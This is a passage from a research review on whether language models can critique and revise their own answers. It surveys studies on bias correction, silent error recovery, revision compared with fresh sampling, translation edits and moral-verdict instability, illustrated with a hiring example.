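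The corrections mostly worked. On questions about age, Mistral-7B gave an unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after being asked to avoid stereotypes, and 99.3% when it also reasoned before answering. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043.

Correction improved the models' answers more than their ability to recognize faults. On four of six kinds of bias, Mistral-7B was worse at naming the stereotyped group with the correction conversation in its context than without it. On toxicity, the conversation helped it pick the less toxic completion, but its accuracy stayed below the share of completions that correction had made less toxic. Over five rounds, the Llama model's completions became less toxic, but it got worse at picking the less toxic one and ended up less accurate than it was without any correction. Gemma-7B was worse at naming the group for gender and race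 throughout, though two of the procedures eventually improved its results for age.

The paper concludes that the models are not morally sensitive to their own answers. The BBQ version supports this only weakly, because its question is about which group people stereotype, not about the model's answer. It also has no "can't tell" option, so a model that has just spent several rounds learning to decline such choices might do badly for that reason alone. The toxicity version is better because it uses the model's own text, but average toxicity was low from the start, so many pairs probably differed very little. A random pair from the middle of a series can also be harder to tell apart than the first and last completions, which determine the share of successful corrections.

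### Outside feedback and the model's own reasoning

The same paper also tested feedback from a larger model, DeepSeek's chat model, which read the small model's answer or reasoning and suggested improvements without giving the answer. For Mistral-7B, this feedback worked better on every task than the plain request to avoid stereotypes or toxicity. It brought the toxicity score down to 0.022, though the score was slightly worse, at 0.029, when Mistral-7B also wrote out its reasoning.

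To explain this, the researchers wrote sentences that support the right answer, such as a statement that the answer is unknown. They then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for these sentences and those for the feedback or the reasoning. The feedback was highly similar to the supporting sentences. But in the stereotype tasks, Mistral-7B's new reasoning was less similar to them when it wrote with the feedback than without it. In the toxicity task, the feedback made almost no difference to the reasoning.

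The researchers also measured how much the probability of the desired answer changed when a piece of text was added to the context. By this measure, the model's own reasoning influenced the answer more than the feedback did. The researchers describe the reasoning and the feedback as in conflict, which is partly why they conclude that the models use feedback poorly.

That conclusion looks too strong given Gemma-7B's scores. When the model was asked to avoid stereotypes and then reasoned, 55% of its answers on gender were unbiased in both the first and last rounds. With outside feedback from the second round on, the figure rose to 68%. On age, the final scores were 43% without feedback and 58% with it. So the feedback helped this model a good deal, even alongside its own reasoning. Similarity to a supporting sentence is an indirect measure, and a revision can improve an answer without raising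 that similarity.

In the first round, Gemma gave unbiased answers on gender 74% of the time when it reasoned without being asked to avoid stereotypes, but only 55% of the time when it was asked to avoid them. For this model, at least, the principle seems to have interfered with reasoning that was already working.

### Errors that disappear without comment

A model that reaches the right answer without mentioning an error may still have detected the error internally. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of this in four open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion weights (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

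These models write a passage of reasoning and then a separate answer. The researchers started the reasoning with an error written by GPT-5. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The largest model continued from this error and concluded that she earns $20. It then ended its reasoning and wrote an answer that correctly gave 3 + 4 = 7 and earnings of $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

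Three of the models, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, silently corrected the error on 55% to 77% of school arithmetic problems and openly corrected it on under 6%. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, corrected it silently on 20.1% and openly on 42.7%.

A model might recover silently without detecting the fault, by solving the problem again. The researchers tried to rule that out by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning. The three R1-based models still recovered silently 41% to 67% of the time. But in the duck example the reasoning mentions the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the price, which is enough to redo the calculation. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, since silent recovery was also common on newly written problems.

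Phan and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for the final answer in runs with a planted error and in ordinary runs, using only cases where both answers were right. The comparison gave them a steering vector, which they call the critique vector. When they mapped it onto the model's vocabulary, the top-ranked words included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

A linear probe could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly, but it might have been responding to the faulty reasoning in the context. So the researchers trained another probe only on runs with a planted error, to separate those that recovered from those that didn't. Given one run that recovered and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 89% to 99% of the time on school arithmetic. But the hidden states came from the final answers, and an answer that recovers contradicts the reasoning before it, while most of the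 others repeat it. The probe could be detecting that contradiction rather than a signal that caused the correction.

Steering provides better evidence, because adding the vector made all four models 1 to 7 percentage points better at finding mistakes in puzzle solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected, and subtracting it made them 2 to 5 points worse. On problems with a planted error, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just over 50% with it subtracted. Adding the model's own representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The vector therefore affects how well these models detect errors, although adding it also made Qwen3-4B slightly more likely to object to correct solutions.

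The models were far worse at correcting their own mistakes than the planted ones. On school arithmetic without planted text, the smallest R1-based model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of questions. Its final answer corrected the error on 1.9% of questions, about one in nine of those with wrong reasoning, which was the highest rate of any model. This is probably because a model can easily get 3 + 4 right on a second attempt, whereas a misunderstanding that caused an error in its own reasoning will probably mislead it again.

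### What an unmentioned fault means

A model may have detected a violation even if its critique doesn't mention it. In both arithmetic studies, models often corrected errors that they never mentioned. Chen and colleagues' models also pointed out many errors they had not pointed out before when the same claims appeared under another label, so they could evidently check those claims even though their first responses didn't show it.

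But a silent correction doesn't prove that the model noticed the fault. In the hiring case, suppose the critique doesn't mention Maria's children and the revision leaves them out. The model may have noticed the stereotype without writing that down, or it may have written a new recommendation without checking the old one and happened not to repeat the remark. Either process could produce the same critique and revision.

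There is also less reason to expect that the model recognizes a stereotype without saying so than that it recognizes a planted error this way. The model wrote the remark about Maria's children, so whatever led it to treat children as a reason against her may also affect its critique. Similarly, errors in a model's own reasoning mostly survived into the final answer. The moral self-distinguishing results also suggest this, but they come from three small models and a test with the problems described above.

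A researcher could find out more by showing the model its draft as advice from another manager, with the same principle and request for a critique. If the model now names the remark about children, it was able to recognise the fault all along. The comparison would also need some harmless drafts, such as one that mentions travel because Maria raised it herself. Without them, a model that finds stereotypes in everybody else's advice would seem to have recognised this particular fault. If the model still doesn't mention the remark under any label, and keeps it in the revision, a failure to recognise the fault becomes the more likely explanation.

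## Whether the second answer beats a fresh attempt

A revision can improve on its draft even if the model never recognised the fault. Software picks tokens with some randomness, so a second attempt often differs from the first and is sometimes better. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, so its drafts contain about 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If the model ignores the drafts and answers every question again, it will fix about 24 of the 40 errors and spoil about 24 of the 60 right answers. A researcher who looked only at the errors would report that the model corrects 60% of its mistakes.

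A fair test compares the revision with a fresh attempt, in which the same model answers the same question without seeing the draft. The model writes extra text when it revises, so the fresh attempts should be allowed the same amount.

### Stopping when the answer is right

Huang and colleagues found that the reported gains of two 2023 methods came from using an answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. The model then keeps every right answer and gets more tries at the questions it got wrong. With such a key, a program that guesses at random on four-option questions, without repeating a guess, would score 25% at first, 50% after one retry and 75% after two.

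The gap was widest on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, the score fell to 38.1% after one round of revision and 41.8% after two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to find problems may push the model towards one of them. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 82.0% to 79.5% after one round and 80.0% after two.

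Both models are long out of date, but newer work can have the same flaw. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new, clear trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Judge models identified the failures. The tested models then explained what had gone wrong, wrote themselves advice and tried again, and the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

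Only the failures got another try, so the score couldn't fall. If a retry were just a fresh attempt with a 23% chance of success, it would fix about 18 of the 77 failures in every 100 and bring the total to 41%. This rough figure is probably a little high, because many of the failures came from models that rarely succeeded. Still, by this estimate, fresh attempts alone would account for most of the gain. The models also repeated the same kind of fault in about 81% of the cases the researchers categorised, even though the rules were in the prompt and the models had just written about what went wrong.

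Using the answer key to choose which answers to revise causes a related problem. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong answers to school arithmetic problems and asked for corrections. DeepSeek-Chat, which had got 94.0% of the problems right, fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5, which had got 66.4% right, fixed 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku, which had got 70.4% right, fixed 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix.

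The evidence for a paradox is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes both of the other rates. A strong model's errors also tend to be on the hardest problems, where a fresh attempt would probably fail too. Without a comparison with fresh attempts, the lower rate could be due to harder problems rather than weakness at revising.

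### The same budget spent on new attempts

The simplest way to use extra generated text is to ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. When each method used nine responses, self-consistency scored 88.2% on school arithmetic, compared with 83.0% for the debate.

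Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched the budgets more closely by counting every token that each of seven methods generated, including critiques, and working out what voting would have scored with the same number. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and voting was reliably better in ten. On competition problems with the largest model, Self-Refine, the critique-and-rewrite method, scored 66.7%, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 73.0%.

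Self-Refine did little harm to accuracy, though. In five of the six combinations of model and task, its final accuracy was identical to that of a single unrevised answer. It lost to voting because its revisions used extra tokens without raising the score, while several fresh attempts would have raised it.

Mirzaei also had each model write eight answers and pick the best, then compared its pick with the one chosen by voting, meaning the most common of the eight. With the smallest model, voting beat the model's pick by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two tasks. With the largest, the difference shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Self-Refine still lost to voting at that size, so larger models may be better at choosing among answers without being better at rewriting them.

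Some evidence favors revision over fresh attempts. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that attempts building on earlier ones beat independent attempts at equal compute for newer open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. Its method also used a weighted vote, so revision may not explain the whole gain. *Learning to Refine* (2025) found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights did better on competition mathematics when they combined several drafts into a new answer than when they answered once. It also notes that a plain vote over the same drafts can help a good deal, so the vote is the right baseline there too.

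### Second attempts by models and by people

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave models and people the same revision task. Each first answered from the question alone, then saw the question again with an earlier answer and could keep or change that answer. The earlier answer could be the reviser's own or someone else's. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, about five per item.

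One task had 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, which asked for the rationale that best matched a given answer. Another was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews. The third had 250 questions about the order of events, and a judge model marked the free-form answers.

| Reviser | Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy |
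|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

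The models' errors on film ratings grew by between 5.1% and 29.2%, while people's shrank by 17.8%. People had more room to improve, since their first ratings were worse than any model's. The mathematics result is harder to explain that way, because people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at about 83%, and then people gained 5 points while the model lost 1.4.

Tao and colleagues also compared revisions with fresh attempts, running each model ten times each way. On mathematics, seeing the draft made no reliable difference for four of the five models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with it (80.9%) than without it (82.9%). On film ratings, all five did worse with the draft. The paper says that no model gained significantly from its draft on any task, but its figures show one small, statistically significant gain, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the order of events (54.8% with the draft and 53.0%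 without).

The wording of the request explains part of the harm. In the second-pass prompt, the researchers attributed the draft to "another annotator" and asked the models to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead asked them to change a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often, and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the mathematics test with two newer models. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The GPT-5-mini drop could easily be noise, but the GPT-5.2 drop is larger than the usual variation between runs.

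### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues describe these changes as gains or losses of information. If *x* is the question, *y* the right answer, *a*₁ the draft and *a*₂ the revision, they define the gain as

ΔI = I(*y*; *a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁).

This is the amount that the revision reveals about the right answer to someone who already has the question and the draft. To estimate it, the researchers ran each model ten times and used the share of runs that gave the right answer:

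estimated gain = log₂(share right after revision) − log₂(share right before).

If five runs out of ten were right before revision and eight after it, the gain would be log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the number fell from five to four, the loss would be 0.32 bits. For film ratings, the formula is half of log₂(error before / error after), which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a loss of about 0.18 bits.

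The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is accuracy or error on another scale, so it adds no separate evidence. It also differs from the quantity they define. Mutual information, the I in the first formula, cannot be negative, but the estimate was negative for most models.

From this they conclude that, in general, without outside information "self-conditioned revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the target". The reasoning resembles the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a message can't increase the information it contains about its source. The model wrote the draft using the question and some random picks, so the draft can't contain anything about the right answer that wasn't already in the question, and adding it to the context shouldn't help.

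The conclusion doesn't follow for mathematics, because the same argument would imply that working through a problem on paper can't help anyone. A well-posed question already determines its answer, so there was no uncertainty in the theorem's sense to reduce, even before the first attempt. A model gets the answer wrong because it hasn't done enough of the right computation.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction precise. An intercepted coded message may contain an opponent's plans, but it's useless to someone who can't decode it. Decoding adds no information in the classical sense, but it creates information that the reader can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also shows how computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. Revision is computation too, so it could extract something that the first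 attempt missed. The people in Tao and colleagues' study seem to have done this, since they improved with only the task and an earlier answer in front of them.

The argument is stronger for film ratings, because two reviewers could write much the same words and give a 7 and an 8, and no amount of further thought would recover that difference. But this only limits how much the ratings could improve. It doesn't explain why they got worse. The decline must have come from the request, the draft or the way the models respond to them.

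One test shows that a little outside information isn't always enough for a model to correct a wrong answer. Tao and colleagues told each model whether its mathematics answer was right or wrong, without giving the correct one. After a wrong answer, a random guess among the other three options succeeds a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer in 41.3% of these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.2%. GPT-4o matched chance, and Mistral Large and Llama reached only about 17%. Much of the improvement from this feedback came from models keeping answers that were already right, as with Huang and colleagues' answer key.

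### How much work the second pass does

If revision helps by adding computation, its value should depend on how much useful work the second pass allows. Tao and colleagues' prompts asked for an answer and a comment of one or two sentences. Models that don't reason at length before answering had almost no room to work anything out, so their flat results are weak evidence about longer revisions. DeepSeek-R1 does reason at length, but it could also do so in the first pass, where it scored 94.8% on mathematics. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), a more optimistic study, also compares revision to writing out reasoning step by step. It recommends making neutral requests and picking tokens without randomness, although it tested only four models and gave no error bars.

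Reasoning models often keep going after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of math problems. Another model marked every place where a solution reached a possible final answer. In over 90% of cases, a right answer was followed by another right answer, or a wrong answer by the same wrong answer. For most models, less than 2% of cases went from a wrong answer to a right one.

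Everything after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That is a small gain for that many tokens on average, but it matters more on hard problems. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its score on a difficult 2025 competition from 70.8% to 65.0%. The count also starts only when a complete answer appears, so it leaves out corrections made partway through a calculation. Much of a reasoning model's useful revision may happen before that point.

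*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on some tasks, especially Boolean satisfiability, a puzzle that asks for a set of true and false values that meets a long list of conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check against the list. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. It turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

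Results on other tasks were weaker. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, which fresh attempts could also produce. Two judge models then rated 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle by how easily someone could check an answer. Revision tended to help more when answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, although the judges rated those fairly hard to check, and lowered scores by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there is little to check.

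Revision itself may not explain these gains. For satisfiability, the first prompt was to analyse the formula and give a solution, and the second was to go through the conditions one by one. On some of the other puzzles, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the later prompts included an instruction to examine its reasoning. The model therefore had instructions to do more work on the second pass, as well as its draft. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second pass with repeated sampling, or with a fresh attempt that had the same instruction to check each step.

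### When the principle is new information

A principle changes the comparison. The manager who asks for advice without stereotypes adds a requirement that wasn't in the first request, which narrows what counts as a good answer, even though the principle isn't feedback on the draft.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference such criteria can make. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements that an answer must meet in full to pass. When the researchers asked for improvements without showing the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% over four revisions, and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. When they showed Gemini the checklist after its draft, its pass rate rose to 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the last. Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 4.7% to 48.2%.

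Those checklists are far more specific than a typical principle. The researchers wrote most of them with the help of reference answers, so an item can identify the missing content, whereas a model told "do not rely on stereotypes" has to work out which sentence is the problem. In another test, models received only half of the items they needed to fix. They handled those well but struggled with the rest, which suggests that a revision mainly improves what the principle names.

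Some of the gain from revision may also come from criteria that the first prompt could have included. Huang and colleagues tested this on a task from the original Self-Refine study, in which a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt hadn't made clear that all of them were required, and revision raised the share included from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all of the concepts in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% without revision, and revising lowered the figure to 75.1%. *RefineBench* showed its checklist only after the draft, so its large gains combine the effect of seeing the criteria with the effect of revising.

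Reflect passes this test, since its baseline already had the constitution in the prompt, but it hasn't been compared with an alternative that uses as many tokens. For the same number of tokens, the model could write about five answers with the constitution in the prompt and keep the one it rates highest against the principles. Picking the most common answer wouldn't work, because no two pieces of advice are worded alike. Mirzaei's results suggest that small models would choose badly and larger ones less badly.

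Huang and colleagues expected that revision might work better for safety than for reasoning, because they thought models could judge whether an answer is inappropriate more reliably than whether an argument is sound. The weak results on recognising stereotypes make this less certain, at least for small models. None of the models in these comparisons is among the strongest today. Two of the more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested on mathematics, puzzles and a word game, not on moral principles.

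The manager could run a small version of the missing test by opening a new chat, adding "do not rely on stereotypes" to the original request and collecting, say, 100 fresh answers to compare with 100 revisions of the draft about Maria's children. If 88 of the fresh answers and 90 of the revisions left the children out, nearly all of the improvement would come from stating the principle. The manager could also compare the recommendations. If the fresh answers were split between Daniel and Maria while nearly all the revisions stayed with Daniel, the draft would still be influencing the advice, even in revisions that no longer mentioned the children.

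## What a revision changes in the text

When a model rewrites the advice about Daniel and Maria, it can change the wording, the reasons or the recommendation. All three appear in the same few sentences, so a reader can easily mistake heavy rewording for different advice. The best measurements of rewording come from translation and editing, where the model also rewrites a draft already in its context, but no moral principle is involved.

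### Polishing and repair

In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models, from Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2, translate literary texts and then revise the translations up to four times. The texts covered seven language pairs, six of them from English.

Models rewrote a much smaller share of the text when they had to return more of it at once. Those that revised one segment at a time, usually a sentence, typically changed 25% to 40% of the text. When they had to return a whole passage of about 2,000 words, most changed far less, often under 5%. The models had the full translation in context in both cases. A light edit may therefore be due to the length of the answer rather than a lack of faults.

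Tan and colleagues conclude that models polish the whole text instead of finding and fixing errors the way a human editor does. DeepSeek-V3's revisions altered 13.0% to 28.8% of the words in translations from English, and 10.1% in those from Japanese into Chinese. The researchers used the probability a model gives each word as a measure of its confidence. They then calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered word had lower confidence than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The average was 0.503, and chance would give 0.5.

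The AUC alone doesn't establish this, because a model can be confident in a mistake. If the model repaired only its confident mistakes, the AUC would also show no preference for low-confidence words. Better evidence comes from professional translators, who scored the work of four models before and after a general request to improve it.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
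| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Revision sometimes makes a translation more accurate, but it improves fluency more reliably. Every model's translations read better after revision, but only GPT-OSS-120B's, which were the least accurate at first, became more faithful to the original. Revision did better in a smaller test, where translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first and revised passages side by side. They preferred the revised version for accuracy 50.0% of the time and the first version 15.7% of the time, with the rest tied. Most of that advantage came from Spanish, where they preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German.

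Naming a target for the revision had some effect. On an automatic score, a general request to revise lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3's translations by 0.2 points, while a request to focus on accuracy raised it by 1.0. A principle also names a target, so it might steer a revision in the same way, but this is a small difference for one model.

### The pull of the model's own style

Tan and colleagues describe revision as a move towards the kind of text the revising model prefers, with the draft limiting how far the text moves. They tested this by having models revise each other's work. DeepSeek-V3's first translations scored 85.7, which fell to 75.9 after one round of revision by Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's first translations scored 64.8, which rose to 83.1 after one round of revision by DeepSeek and 88.3 after three.

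DeepSeek-V3 assigned its revision a higher probability than its first translation when it was not shown the source text, which fits a move towards more natural prose. When it was shown the source, it assigned the revision a lower probability. This second result is less informative, because the model had written its first translation by picking the most probable token at each step, so almost any rewrite would have scored lower.

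If a model has a preferred form, repeated revision should reach it and stop. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. With the randomness setting at zero, the first round changed an average of 5.9% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. The abstracts first came back unchanged after an average of 2.6 rounds. With normal randomness, the tenth round still changed about 0.55%.

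The prompt partly explains why the editing stopped, since it included instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrase. Wu and colleagues also measured how much each abstract changed from one round to the next, not whether different abstracts became more alike. An answer can stop changing without satisfying a principle, and a revision loop may not settle if the request keeps changing. In the Constitutional AI example about stealing from a grocery store, one round moved the point about illegality to the front and the next removed it.

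*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a shared style, although people wrote the drafts in the study. Eighty-six university students wrote essays on self-driving cars in 2021, then revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

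Researchers compared the vocabulary of drafts and revisions using a measure that is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word choices diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's scored nearly three times as high as the students'. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed either by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

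On a map of the essays' overall meaning, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. A model revising its own draft starts much closer to its usual style, so the changes would probably be smaller. But the direction still matters for the hiring case, because a revision may sound more formal and balanced due to how the model tends to edit, whatever the principle was.

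### New reasons for the same answer

An edit to the wording can reverse the reason for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place, as one of the student essays shows. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America was not ready, at least until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The reason now supports the opposite conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often such reversals happen.

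In their work on Reflect-Reasoning, a method that trains a model to critique and revise its answers, Bell and colleagues counted refusals across all their models and test sets. The untrained models, with the constitution in their prompts, refused 3,224 times, and the trained models refused 3,179 times. The explanations changed more. The share of refusals that appealed to a principle rose from 81.9% to 92.5%, and the share that offered an alternative rose from 66.4% to 91.1%.

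An explanation and an alternative are improvements for someone whose request has been refused. But the similar totals don't show that each decision stayed the same. The totals would be identical if the trained models had answered 345 questions that the untrained models refused, and refused 300 others that the untrained models answered. The comparison is also between two versions of each model, so it can't isolate the effect of one revision on one draft.

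A better explanation also isn't necessarily the reason for the decision. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined how 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, justify their answers to six classic moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his wife. Judge models sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal ethical principles.

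The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher would, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, meaning that training has given models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

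The researchers' evidence on choices is more mixed. Reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices they placed at a lower stage. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether to steal the drug, so assigning a stage to the choice is questionable. The judge models may also favour language that their own training encouraged.

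The study had no revision step, but it suggests that models very readily produce lofty moral language, whatever the dilemma. So if the rewritten hiring advice appeals to fairness and dignity, that is only weak evidence that the principle affected the decision.

### Verdicts that change with the order of writing

A critique makes the model write about the case before it gives its new verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested something close to this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault, sometimes giving the verdict before the explanation and sometimes after it.

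Switching the order changed 22.8% of the verdicts on 100 posts, ranging from 13% for Claude to 30% for Qwen. When the models judged the full collection of 2,939 posts three times with the same prompt, their verdicts varied in 8.3% of cases. The gap between these figures probably overstates the effect of the order. The 100 posts were chosen to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the sample had more of the ambiguous cases, where verdicts vary even with the same prompt.

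Explaining first lowered the share of cases in which the models put all the blame on one side from 71.0% to 67.2%. Many verdicts changed, but the net shift was small, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

Longer reasoning didn't eliminate the instability. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the study's 1,200 test items. When a model rechecked its conclusion in its written reasoning under all three of the prompts compared, its verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, so hard cases probably produced both the rechecking and the unstable verdicts.

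van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the models' explanations as rationalisations that depend on the verdict. That is plausible when the verdict comes first, because the model has already written it by the time it starts to explain. A critique comes before the revised verdict, so it can at least affect what follows. But the choice between Daniel and Maria is close, and close cases are the ones most likely to flip for incidental reasons. If the recommendation switches to Maria after a critique, the switch may come from the extra writing and not from the principle.

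### An added caveat and a changed recommendation

Suppose the manager asks twice for a rewrite that doesn't rely on stereotypes. One revision reads, "Daniel is probably the safer choice, since the role involves so much travel. Maria is also a strong candidate, and many parents travel for work without difficulty." The other reads, "I would choose Maria, because she has managed a larger team. Daniel's knowledge of the region is useful, but she can learn it. Ask them both about travel."

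The revision that keeps Daniel drops the blunt remark and adds a caveat, but its argument is nearly the same. It still treats travel as a problem for Maria alone, and the only thing in her file that suggests a difficulty is that she has children. The revision that picks Maria changes both the recommendation and the reason for it.

Both revisions could score equally well on a harmlessness measure like the one in Constitutional AI, because both are courteous and free of insults. For example, if a judge gave the draft 2 out of 5 and each revision 5, both would gain three points. *Statutory AI* (2026), which critiques and revises answers against articles of law, uses judge models to decide whether the original answer was harmful and whether the revised one still contains harmful content. These yes-or-no judgments give no partial credit for a softer tone, but a judge could easily find no harmful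 content in either revision.

The caveat might even score higher. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of safety and found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew their preferences by 98% in the worst case. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how chat models respond to people in distress, cites this result as a reason to score specific qualities, such as crisis detection, instead of safety in general.

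A revision that adds text without changing the advice deserves credit when the principle calls for the added content. In one example from the Reflect paper by Bell and colleagues, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The draft lists licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and the model rates it 2 out of 5 for considering all cultural perspectives. The revision names the same places and adds a paragraph on how communities differ over gun ownership. In another example, the model declines to explain how to harass people online but gives its refusal low marks for humour and for stating its confidence. The revision still refuses, but it also compares a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives and mentions how sure one can be about the effects of harassment.

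A principle against stereotypes is different because it concerns what the recommendation depends on. A researcher could measure that without deciding which applicant is better, by preparing 100 pairs of files that are identical except that Maria has children in one file of each pair. Suppose the model recommends Maria in 50 of the files without children, both before and after revision. In the files with children, its drafts recommend her in only 30, a gap of 20. If its revisions recommend her in 32, the gap is still 18, even if none of them mentions the children. If they recommend her in 49, the gap has almost disappeared.

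### When the wording is the fault

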